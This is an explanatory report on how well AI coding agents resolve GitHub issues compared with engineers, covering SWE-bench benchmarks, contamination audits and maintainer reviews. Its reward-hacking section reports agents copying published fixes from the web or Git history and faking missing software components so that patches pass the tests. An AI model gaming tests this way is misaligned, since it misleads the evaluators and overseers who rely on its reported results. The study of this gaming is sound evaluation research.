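# Can AI coding agents resolve GitHub issues as well as expert engineers, and what follows for safety

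## How an issue becomes a merged change, and what expert level means

Coding agents are AI systems that change software on request. A person gives the agent a written bug report or feature request, and the agent finds the relevant code, changes it, runs it and submits the result for approval. People disagree about how close these systems come to expert engineers, partly because "expert" covers people whose abilities vary widely and partly because researchers measure success in different ways. The answer matters for AI safety because an agent that can repair software unaided can also damage it without help, and one operator can run many copies at any hour.

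### From report to merge

Most of the evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and jointly develop software. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and the history of changes to them. Users can file issues, which are written reports that describe a bug or ask for a change, in the project's tracker. Maintainers have the authority to review changes and accept them into the project, while everyone else can only propose changes.

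A small bug in scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, illustrates how an issue becomes a merged change. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces the record. A user noticed that one of the library's text-processing functions accepted an option named `copy` but ignored it, because a line further down always set the value to `False`. The user filed an issue that linked to both lines and asked whether they were missing something. Nothing had crashed, so whoever took up the report had to work out whether the behaviour was a mistake, and then whether to make the option work or remove it.

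The next stage was a pull request, a proposed code change that a contributor submits to a project for review. It shows the lines to be removed and added, and has a discussion thread attached. The change that came out of this discussion left `copy` in place, still without effect, but added a warning that the option was unused, deprecated (marked for removal) since version 0.22, and due to be removed in version 0.24.

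The pull request also contained an automated test, a short program that runs part of the software and checks the result. This one calls the function with `copy=True` and fails unless the exact warning appears. Large projects have thousands of such tests, and a continuous integration (CI) service runs them on each new pull request, usually along with a linter, which checks formatting and common mistakes. A clean CI run is evidence only that the change breaks nothing the tests cover, so code review follows, in which a maintainer reads the changed lines, asks questions and requests revisions. Once satisfied, the maintainer merges the pull request, accepting it into the project's main code. If the change causes problems later, someone can submit a revert, a new change that undoes it.

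### How a coding agent does the same work

A coding agent is a language model running in a loop with tools that let it read, edit and execute code. The model only produces text. The harness, which many authors call the "scaffold", is the software around the model. It supplies the instructions and tools, runs the commands the model writes and returns the output to the model as new text. It also determines how many turns the loop may take, which files the agent may change and whether the agent can access the internet.

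Another bug from OpenAI's examples suits a walk through the loop, because it announces itself with an error. SymPy is a Python library for algebra. A user passed the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)` to its function `kernS` and got a message that the variable `kern` was "referenced before assignment". In Python this means that the function tried to read a variable on a path through the code where no line had yet given it a value. An agent would typically go about it like this:

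1. The harness puts the text of the issue into the model's input, with any house rules the project has for contributors.
2. The model requests a search for `kernS`. The harness runs the search and returns file names and line numbers, and the model opens the function.
3. The model copies the user's example into a scratch file and runs it. If the same error comes back, the agent has reproduced the fault and has a way to check any repair.
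4. The model edits the function so that no path reads `kern` before setting it.
5. The agent runs the example again, then the project's existing tests. A failure sends it back to the edit. It should also add a test of its own; the one in SymPy's actual fix checks that `kernS` now returns the right expression for the user's input.
6. The model writes a description of the change and, if it has permission, opens the pull request.
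7. When a maintainer comments, the harness passes the comment to the model and the loop starts again.

Experiments that grade by tests usually end at step 5, so they don't measure the last two steps, in which a human contributor explains and revises the change.

An agent's score depends a good deal on its harness. One harness, SWE-agent, gives the model a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editing tool with a built-in linter and a search command. These tools work better than ordinary shell commands, according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis of a benchmark of 500 resolved GitHub issues. On that benchmark, a custom harness raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%, and changing the harness raised GPT-4o's from 23% to 33.2%. Some models failed tasks only because they could not call the tools they had. The SWE-bench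 leaderboard has a separate ranking that compares the models themselves by restricting them to bash, a plain command line.

A ranking of coding agents therefore ranks pairs of model and harness. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness first on its Coding Agent Index with 70 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness at 67. In mid-November their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were first and second on the firm's general index, but Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found no gain in coding from the old Astra to the new one. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Fable 5.2 led Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 by five points in blind user votes on front-end code for 16 to 22 November, well inside the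 margin of error. Anthropic's models probably lead, though none of these rankings measures issue resolution alone. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, the current Coding Agent Index gives equal weight to repository changes, command-line work and technical questions.

### Three standards of success

The easiest standard to apply is that the change passes tests. Researchers take an issue that a project has already resolved, give the agent the code from before the fix, and check its change with hidden tests, which are automated checks the agent can't see. The change must make certain failing tests pass without breaking tests that passed before. These tests can reject sensible changes and accept flawed ones. In one scikit-learn task, an agent that made the `copy` option work would have done something sensible but failed, because the hidden test requires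 a warning whose wording doesn't appear in the issue. OpenAI judged that task nearly impossible. Brand and Denain point out that a change can also pass and still introduce bugs, because the benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request touched.

A stricter standard is that a maintainer would merge the change. "Mergeable" here means good enough in correctness, scope, tests and style for a maintainer to accept. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, split this into six criteria:

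- the change solves the problem;
- it breaks nothing else;
- it builds and passes the style checks;
- its own tests are meaningful, which they check by confirming that those tests fail on the old, faulty code;
- it touches only what it needs to;
- it follows the project's conventions and stays readable.

Some shortcomings are blockers, which would lead a maintainer to refuse the change, and others only lower its score. The authors work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent and so has an interest in how the field defines quality, but code reviewers ordinarily make this distinction.

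Code changes that pass the tests are often not good enough to merge. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, which measures AI capabilities, four active maintainers reviewed agents' changes that had passed the hidden tests. They would have rejected roughly half. Some of the rejected changes did not really fix the problem, some broke other code, and some were badly written. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The finding has two caveats. The agents had only one attempt and could not revise their work after feedback. The maintainers also rejected some golden patches, the human-written changes that their projects had merged, because mergeability is a judgment on which maintainers do not always agree with one another or with their project's past decisions.

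A merged change can still cause a new bug months later, open a security hole, need a revert or make the next change harder. Lu and colleagues give an example of working code that could cause trouble later. The task was to route all warning messages in a C++ project through one new helper, `LOG_WARNING()`. For messages of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. For now, the user sees the same text as if every line went through the helper. But if someone later changes the helper to send warnings to a file, for example, only the first line will go there. The project's maintainer had made this a reason to block the merge. A reviewer who blocks such a change is predicting trouble, and only the later history of the code can show whether the prediction was right.

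### Who counts as a human expert

"As good as an expert" also needs a person to compare with, and studies use at least three kinds.

An expert can be a skilled engineer who is new to the project. OpenAI hired 93 developers experienced in Python to check its benchmark; they were not necessarily experts in the projects they reviewed, though they had time to familiarise themselves. An expert can also be an experienced regular contributor, who knows where things are, how the project words its warnings and how similar reports were resolved. The highest level is that of the project's best maintainers, who decide what the software should do. More than 20 open-source developers of roughly this last kind wrote the FrontierCode criteria, and each spent over 40 hours on a task. An ordinary pull request gets far less thought, so an agent that fails their criteria may still produce work that a busy project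 would accept.

Time estimates depend on which engineer is used for comparison. According to the estimates attached to SWE-bench Verified, an experienced engineer could fix about 90% of the issues in under an hour. Brand and Denain take that to mean an engineer who knows the code. When METR had engineers fix four issues estimated to take under 15 minutes, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four issues prove little, and nobody recorded how well the engineers knew the projects, which matters when judging whether an agent is faster or slower than a human. The estimates also assume the engineer finds the solution, but OpenAI expected a typical engineer to fail some of the tasks.

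A verdict such as "strong but not top" therefore means little unless it specifies the comparison group. All three people would probably fix the `kernS` error in much the same way, though the newcomer would take longer, so an agent that fixes it has matched all of them. Their responses to the `copy` option would differ. A newcomer might well make it work, a regular contributor would suspect that the project's maintainers would rather remove it, and a leading maintainer could decide to remove it. An agent that made the option work would have matched a competent newcomer but fallen short of the maintainer. The same agent can therefore be ahead of a capable outsider, about level with a regular contributor on routine bugs, and behind the best maintainers on anything that depends on the project's direction.

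An agent also doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. As Brand and Denain note, it was very likely trained on the code of famous public projects, so it isn't really a newcomer to them. It doesn't have this advantage with a company's private code.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

No single kind of study covers all three standards and all three comparison groups, and both findings and benchmarks quickly become outdated. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists 30 November 2026 as the retirement date of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the models that METR's maintainers had judged only that March. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI abandoned its own benchmark 18 months after launching it, citing contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or answers in a model's training data.

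| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks graded by tests | Can the agent make a change that works, given a clear issue? | Quality that no test covers; whether the model had seen the answer |
| Maintainers' judgments | Would the people in charge accept the change? | What happens after merging |
| Timed comparisons with people | How long a job can the agent finish, how reliably, and how fast beside a person? | Whether other engineers would have given another result |
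| Records of real pull requests | What share do projects merge, and what share do they later revert? | How far the choice of tasks and projects explains the difference from human work |
| Data on volume and review | Can reviewers keep up with the amount of agent code? | How good any one change is |
| Security tests | How often does agent code contain holes, and can an attacker steer the agent through the text of an issue? | How often attackers succeed in practice |
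| Incident reports | What have agents done beyond their task? | How rare such cases are among all runs |

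## Benchmarks graded by automated tests

Most claims that coding agents match engineers rest on SWE-bench and its successors, benchmarks made of issues that people have already fixed. In three years the best scores rose from about 2% on the first version to 99% on the newest. Only part of that rise reflects real skill, because the tests can pass wrong fixes and fail correct ones, and the original fixes are public.

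### From a merged pull request to a graded task

For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, then ran the new tests on the code before and after the fix. They discarded a pull request if no test went from failing to passing, or if the software would not install. This left 2,294 tasks, about one for every forty pull requests collected.

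Each task has two lists of hidden tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass with the golden patch, and the PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the patch. A task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes. In the original set, 60% of tasks have just one FAIL_TO_PASS test, while the median task has 51 further tests that check existing behaviour.

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified reproduces a small task that shows the procedure. The task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue is that Django accepts usernames that end in a line break. Two classes in the same file check usernames, one for plain English characters and one for other alphabets, and both use the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The pattern should allow only letters, digits and a few other marks. But in Python the closing `$` matches just before a final line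 break as well as at the very end, so `alice` plus a line break passes the check. In both classes, the golden patch replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

To grade an agent's attempt, the harness applies its change to the old code, adds the tests from the original pull request and runs both lists of tests. At least one FAIL_TO_PASS test must use a name that ends in a line break, which the old code accepts and the repaired code rejects, so that the test fails before the repair and passes after it. An agent that kept the `$` and rejected line breaks in a separate line of code would also pass, because the tests check only behaviour. An agent that repaired one class and forgot the other would fail, provided that the tests cover both. They may not, because the original contributor wrote them to check one particular change and had no reason to think about the changes other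 people might make.

### What the test sets contain

| Test set | Tasks | Where they come from | Size of the golden patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (2023) | 2,294 | 12 public Python projects | 33 lines in 1.7 files on average |
| SWE-bench Verified (2024) | 500 | The same 12 projects, after human screening | 5 lines on average for fixes under 15 minutes, 14 for those of 15 minutes to an hour |
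| SWE-bench Pro (2025) | 731 public, 858 held back, 276 from private companies | 41 projects in several languages | 107 lines in 4.1 files on average |

Django supplies 850 of the original tasks, according to *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026). It supplies nearly half of the tasks in Verified, and Brand and Denain found that five projects account for over 80%. They also cite an Amazon analysis in which 87% of the Verified tasks were classed as bug fixes and 9% as feature requests. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

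SWE-bench Verified contains tasks that passed a strict screening. Three developers rated each of 1,699 tasks, and a severe mark from any one of them removed the task. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks in total, which OpenAI thought was probably too many.

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to be harder and cleaner. They left out trivial edits. They took public projects only under copyleft licences, which they expected to keep the code out of commercial training data, and bought more code from startups. They also rewrote the issues, giving each task a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests call. This prevents some unfair failures, but Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the score therefore measures how well a model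 carries out a detailed specification with the ambiguity already removed.

### From 2% to 99%

In October 2023 the best model on SWE-bench was Claude 2, which resolved 1.96% of the issues. A search program chose some files, and the model wrote its patch from those without running anything, so it was not an agent in the present sense. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files that the golden patch changed, it resolved only 4.8%. GPT-4o reached 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. By February 2026 the top score on Verified was 80.9%, but it had risen only six points in the previous six months.

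OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that the best score on the public part of Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting point is uncertain, because Deng and colleagues' own table lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025, at 43.6%. Some of the rise may therefore come from differences in harness and settings. The newest figure is 99.4%, from a repaired version of Pro in October 2026. These numbers come from four different test sets, so they cannot be plotted as one curve. Each time progress seemed to stop, however, the auditors found that much of the obstacle was in the benchmark.

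### OpenAI's audit of Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures on Verified came from the models or the tests. It picked 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow. One issue was a request for a tool called pyreverse to use type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original contributor wrote but the issue doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses any other name fails before the first check runs. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. A SymPy pull request fixed three separate faults in one function, but the task describes only the third, so models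 that fixed it correctly failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to hard tasks. Still, the 82 flawed tasks are 16% of Verified, well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 after examining 40 unsolved tasks by hand. A model that solved every sound task and failed all 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%, so a higher score would have been a reason for suspicion. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

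OpenAI already had reason to suspect contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, needed a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly require. In its written reasoning, the model stated that a parameter of that name was added around version 4.1. To test for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns on each task. All three could reproduce some golden patches or problem statements from memory. Given only the ID of the username task, Gemini 3 Flash supplied the change from `$` to `\Z` along with the line numbers, so its solving that task is not evidence that it can find a fault.

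OpenAI published the worst examples of contamination but no overall rate, so nobody can adjust a score for it. Epoch AI, the institute that published Brand and Denain's review, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", although it still runs 484 of the tasks without network access.

### The audit of Pro, and some arithmetic

In February OpenAI advised other developers to move to Pro, but in July it withdrew the advice. An automated filter had checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In the first, agents ran the tests and studied the code, and a researcher made the final judgment; this flagged 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers assessed each task and flagged 249, or 34.1%. The published estimate of about 30% lies between these two figures and leaves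 out any flawed task that the automated filter missed.

The flaws were of four kinds:

- overly strict tests, which enforce details of the implementation that the instructions do not mention;
- underspecified instructions, which omit something the tests require;
- low-coverage tests, which check too little and let incomplete fixes pass;
- misleading instructions, which point the model towards behaviour that the tests reject.

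A high score is hard to reconcile with so many broken tasks. A model that passes 80.3% of 731 tasks passes 587 and fails 144. If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 219 are broken. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, which is the most favourable assumption for the benchmark, the model still passed 219 − 144 = 75 broken tasks. If its failures were spread evenly over sound and broken tasks, it passed about 176 broken ones.

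Low-coverage tests explain only part of this, because they are too easy to pass. For about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers chose low coverage more often than any other label. The model passed at least 105 of the 249 tasks they counted as broken. Even if it passed all of the low-coverage tasks, that leaves 36 or more passes on tasks whose main flaw should have made a correct solution fail. The same calculation with the lower counts from the agents' review leaves 26.

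A model can pass such a task honestly if it uses the conventions of the surrounding code to guess what the tests require. It could also have memorized the original fix, but OpenAI's probes found less contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete golden patch. A simpler possibility is that the agent looked up the fix.

### Agents that look up the published fix

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the intended task. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) measured one form of it for Cursor, which sells a coding agent and has its own model, Composer. A second model read the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on all 731 public Pro tasks, without knowing which attempts had passed, and judged whether the agent had worked out the fix or retrieved it. It judged that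 the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts.

The agent obtained the fix in two main ways. In 57% of all attempts, it found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's history in Git, a program that records every change made to the project. The copies of the projects that Cursor used still contained the changes made after the issue, including the fix.

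Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access except to the servers that supply software packages. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than a percentage point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages, Opus 4.8 fell by 9.1 points.

Opus 4.8 passed about 637 tasks on Pro (87.1%) and copied the answer on 63% of those, or about 400. When it could not access the answers, it passed about 100 fewer tasks. Even if it had copied on all 100, it could solve roughly three quarters of the copied tasks unaided. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report a similar proportion in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. One frontier model copied the fix from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved 237 of them after they blocked the site. Most of the copying was therefore unnecessary, but it inflated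 the scores by more than the usual gap between leading models. Since some models copy more than others, it can also change their ranking.

Jain concludes that newer models cheat far more than older ones, but the evidence is mixed. GPT models showed smaller gaps and no such increase, and Jain notes that the rate depends on the prompt, with more attempts when models were told to keep working without stopping. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for the later Claude Opus 5, only 32 of 642 runs contacted a site that hosts code. They had already removed the history, and their set-up differed from Cursor's in other ways, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

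A sensible engineer would also look for an existing fix, and nothing suggests that the agents in Cursor's runs were told not to. But an open issue has no published fix to find, so a score that depends on finding one doesn't show how well an agent would resolve open issues. Training may also strengthen the habit. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which the model could access copies of the reference code. The model used them in 12.33% of all its attempts on one group of tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The training in effect rewarded retrieval until the developers removed the leaks.

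Published scores on SWE-Bench Pro are hard to compare because testers did not all block the same ways for agents to look up the existing fixes. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how its team hid the repository history and blocked access to GitHub, and warns that the official copies of the benchmark may still let agents find the fixes.

### The repaired version of Pro

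Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI (which made the original Pro) and Reflection AI, spent 404 hours of engineers' time on repairs. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and threw out 89. About half of the problems were in grading scripts and software set-up. Setting aside those tasks and a few miscellaneous ones leaves 212, or 29% of the benchmark, with faulty instructions or tests. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, though the categories do not match exactly.

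Most of the repaired instructions gained a requirement that the tests had always checked. One task concerns a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the program had to return `Sample` to pass the tests, but agents that followed the instructions wrote code that returned `Sample.app`. No agent solved the task with the original instructions, but all five systems solved it once the instructions said to drop the `.app` ending.

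Under the new rules, the agent can contact only the server that runs its own model, and each patch is graded on a fresh copy of the project. The fresh copy proved necessary because some agents that could not download a software component made a fake version of it on the test machine. Gemini did this in three tasks, and Opus 5 and an open-weight model called Inkling did it too. Their patches passed on the machine with the fake component but failed on the clean one.

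With these rules in force, Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the 642 tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 resolved 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. The cheapest systems resolved 87% to 90%. Scores differed more on a subset of 51 hard tasks, of which Opus 5 solved 98.0%, Astra 90.2%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 only 52.9%. Dan and colleagues also tried three models in several harnesses. The choice of harness changed the scores of two models by less than two points and Inkling's by 7.5, whereas on Verified it had changed some older models' scores by ten points or more.

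This is the strongest evidence for the agents from test-graded benchmarks, but it has limitations. The fixes were public before the evaluated models existed, so the models may have seen them in training, and blocking network access doesn't stop a model from recalling them. The repairs also tended to favour the agents, because one of the two audits began from tasks that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had failed, and so was more likely to catch their unfair failures than their undeserved passes.

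The third concerns wrong patches that pass the tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a model to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. It succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired Pro. A stronger model succeeded on more than half of 49 tasks from Verified. These rates show how often a model can pass the tests with a wrong patch when it tries to. Agents that are trying to solve the issue seldom produce such patches. On DeepSWE, a different benchmark, Rajan's reviewing models judged only 12 of 1,344 passing patches to be wrong. The weakness therefore matters more for training, where a model has thousands of chances to discover what the tests accept, than for interpreting today's scores.

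### Fresh issues and private code

The most direct way to avoid contamination is to test models on issues newer than they are. SWE-rebench does this every month. For February 2026, AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% on 57 new tasks and GPT-5.2 scored 64.4%. AI-Radar reported that the best entry a month earlier, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, scored 52.9% on 48 tasks and solved 70.8% of them at least once in five tries. Leading models scored around 80% on Verified at the time.

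Contamination may not explain the whole gap, because an automated pipeline collects the SWE-rebench tasks, and these could easily include flawed tests of the kind OpenAI found by hand. The samples are also small. With 57 tasks, chance alone can move a score by about 12 points in either direction. AI Productivity notes that the organisers dropped a limit of 80 steps per attempt between January and February, so the rise in scores between those months does not show that the models improved. Several newer generations have since replaced the models tested, and there is not yet a score on fresh issues to compare with the 99% on repaired Pro.

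Testing on private code is the other way to avoid the problem. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result in September 2025, resolving 17.8% of the 276 tasks that Deng and colleagues drew from startups' code. GPT-5 scored 15.7% on these tasks and 41.8% on the public ones. Familiarity with the public projects could explain the difference, but the private code could also be harder or worse documented. The figures are over a year old, and the best scores on the public tasks have since risen by tens of percentage points.

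Cursor also argues for private benchmarks because public ones consist mostly of bug fixes, and because most real requests allow many valid solutions, which fixed tests penalise. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.8% on Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, and Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%. Digital Applied (2026) points out that Cursor built, ran and scored the test without saying how many tasks it contains. Keeping a benchmark private protects it against leaks but makes its results harder to trust, because outsiders can't check it.

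A third approach is to write new tasks for public projects. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) reports that DeepSWE has 113 such tasks in 91 projects, and that its makers never merged the solutions into those projects. Even so, Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself* reports that DeepSWE's makers, who had caught Claude Opus reading answers out of project histories, exposed an answer to a model in the same way and had to retract some of their own scores.

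### What a pass shows about work on a live tracker

Brand and Denain wrote in 2025 that near-perfect scores on Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. Verified scores no longer provide that evidence because of contamination, but the results on repaired Pro support much the same conclusion and extend it to larger changes and more languages. The best agents nearly always produce code that passes the tests when they have a clear specification, a well-known project and a working set-up. Memory alone would be hard to accept as an explanation for the 99% score, because no model tested could recite a whole golden patch from Pro, although those were older models.

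A live issue tracker is harder than SWE-bench because of how researchers choose the benchmark's tasks. An issue gets into SWE-bench only after somebody has decided that the fault is real, found a repair, written a test for it and persuaded a maintainer to merge the result, so the agent starts with those decisions already made. In a live tracker, some reports repeat earlier ones, complain about intended behaviour or leave out what is needed to reproduce the fault, and others ask for features that the maintainers don't want. The right response may be a question or a polite refusal, but neither can earn a point in SWE-bench because an agent that changes nothing fails every task. SWE-bench also requires the original pull request to include tests, which makes the tasks easier still because it favours small, isolated faults over questions of design.

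The selected tasks are still harder than ordinary engineering work in some ways. A human contributor can ask a maintainer which behaviour is wanted and revise the change when a check fails, while the benchmark agent has to guess. A reasonable guess that turns out wrong fails the hidden tests just as a blunder does. Better instructions reduce that unfairness, but they also make the task less like the vague reports that engineers receive.

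The scores also don't establish whether agents are better or worse than human engineers. OpenAI did not measure how many of the Verified tasks a typical engineer would fail. For repaired Pro, Dan and colleagues kept a rewritten instruction only if a second engineer had solved the task from the text alone. This rule guaranteed human success on those tasks, so they don't provide a human success rate to compare with 99.4%.

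Each score also covers only a single patch. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives an agent 20 successive requests on the same code. The agent has to build on its own earlier work, right or wrong, and after each request the benchmark reruns the hidden tests for all the previous ones. This exposes regressions and accumulated errors that a benchmark misses if it restores the human-written code before every task. Because tests check only behaviour, they also pass many changes that a maintainer would reject, as METR found.

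## Experiments in which maintainers judge the code

METR asked project maintainers to review agents' patches and say whether they would accept them. For its FrontierCode benchmark, Cognition instead had maintainers write down their standards, which software now applies to each new model's code. METR's results come from real reviews, but only of models from 2024 and 2025. FrontierCode covers models from autumn 2026. The best score on its newest version is 45.5%, which is hard to interpret because nobody has published what a human engineer would score.

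### METR's blind review

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing tool). Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 95 come from these three projects. The agents' test scores on those 95 issues were close to their scores on all 500, so the sample doesn't seem unusually easy or hard.

The patches came from runs that Epoch AI had already made with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR removed stray debugging files and uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches, along with 47 golden patches covering a random half of the issues. They knew some of the patches came from people, but not which ones. Some maintainers may have guessed,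 since agents write code in recognisable ways and the golden patches were already part of the projects.

For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any refusal, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. Continuous integration does not run on such old versions, so the maintainers had no linter or test results of their own. METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. This made the review more lenient than a real one.

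METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the hidden tests. OpenAI's audit found tests in the same benchmark that reject correct work, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption. METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and they would have accepted a failing patch for only one issue. METR did not choose the patches at random, so the true acceptance rate could be higher, but correcting for the observed rate barely changed the results.

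The study grew out of a smaller one from 2025, in which METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks without a human baseline. Those tasks were much bigger, with human changes averaging over 500 lines, compared with about 17 for the golden patches in the new sample. The newer study has better judges and more data, but its tasks are small repairs.

### The golden baseline

The maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 golden patches (about 68%), although their projects had merged all of them years earlier. On average they rated the golden patches 90% of the way to mergeable, so much of their disagreement with the earlier decisions was about finishing touches.

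METR treats these refusals as noise in the reviews and corrects for it by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of issues, its corrected rate is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. The test scores don't need correcting, because every golden patch passes the tests.

The correction narrows the average gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate from 34.9 to 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7 on the corrected figure. The five models passed the tests on 30, 51, 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 issues, an average of about 56%. The uncorrected acceptance rate averaged about 21%. Dividing that by 0.68 gives 31%, which is 25 points below the test pass rate. METR's figure of 24.2 comes from unrounded data.

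The finding that maintainers would refuse "roughly half" of the passing patches includes this correction. Before the correction, maintainers accepted about 21 of every 56 passing patches (38%) and refused more than 60%. They accepted 68% of golden patches, so an agent's passing patch was a little over half as likely to be accepted.

Dividing by 0.68 is the right correction if the maintainers rejected golden patches more or less at random, because they would then reject about a third of agents' good work too. But the projects' standards may have risen since the original merges. In that case, some golden patches fall short today, and the uncorrected figures better reflect what a maintainer would accept now.

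The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't account for this. The true acceptance rate for golden patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, which would still leave a corrected gap of roughly 18 to 30 points.

METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting any patch that passed the tests and that the maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable. Around 85% of golden patches reached the 80% mark. Agents still scored only about half as high under this standard as on the tests alone, so fussiness about final details can't be the main reason for the gap.

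### Why the maintainers refused

According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, a meaningful share of the rejections were for patches that didn't properly fix the issue, even though all of them had passed the tests. Maintainers who rejected patches for quality cited faults such as wordy code or ignoring the project's conventions.

The reasons patches fell short varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without really fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 barely raised the number of acceptable patches, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, while GPT-5's code quality was much weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

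METR also converted both kinds of verdict into 50% time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Model | Issues on which it passed the tests (of 95) | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
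| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4 when judged by the tests, but behind it when judged by the maintainers. The exact horizons in minutes are unreliable because SWE-bench gives only a range for each task, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and most of the horizons based on maintainers' judgments fall below nearly all of the data. METR relies only on the finding that the tests overstate the horizon by a large factor.

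The gap also varied by project. After the correction, it was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed pytest, so its larger gap could reflect either unusually demanding project conventions or a strict reviewer.

### Is the gap growing?

METR found some evidence that agents are learning to satisfy tests faster than they are learning to satisfy maintainers, which would make test scores more misleading every year. Over the period covered by the five models, the test score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the corrected acceptance rate. But the standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

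The estimate is also sensitive to which models and repositories are included. When METR kept only models that were the best available at release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the trend was in the opposite direction.

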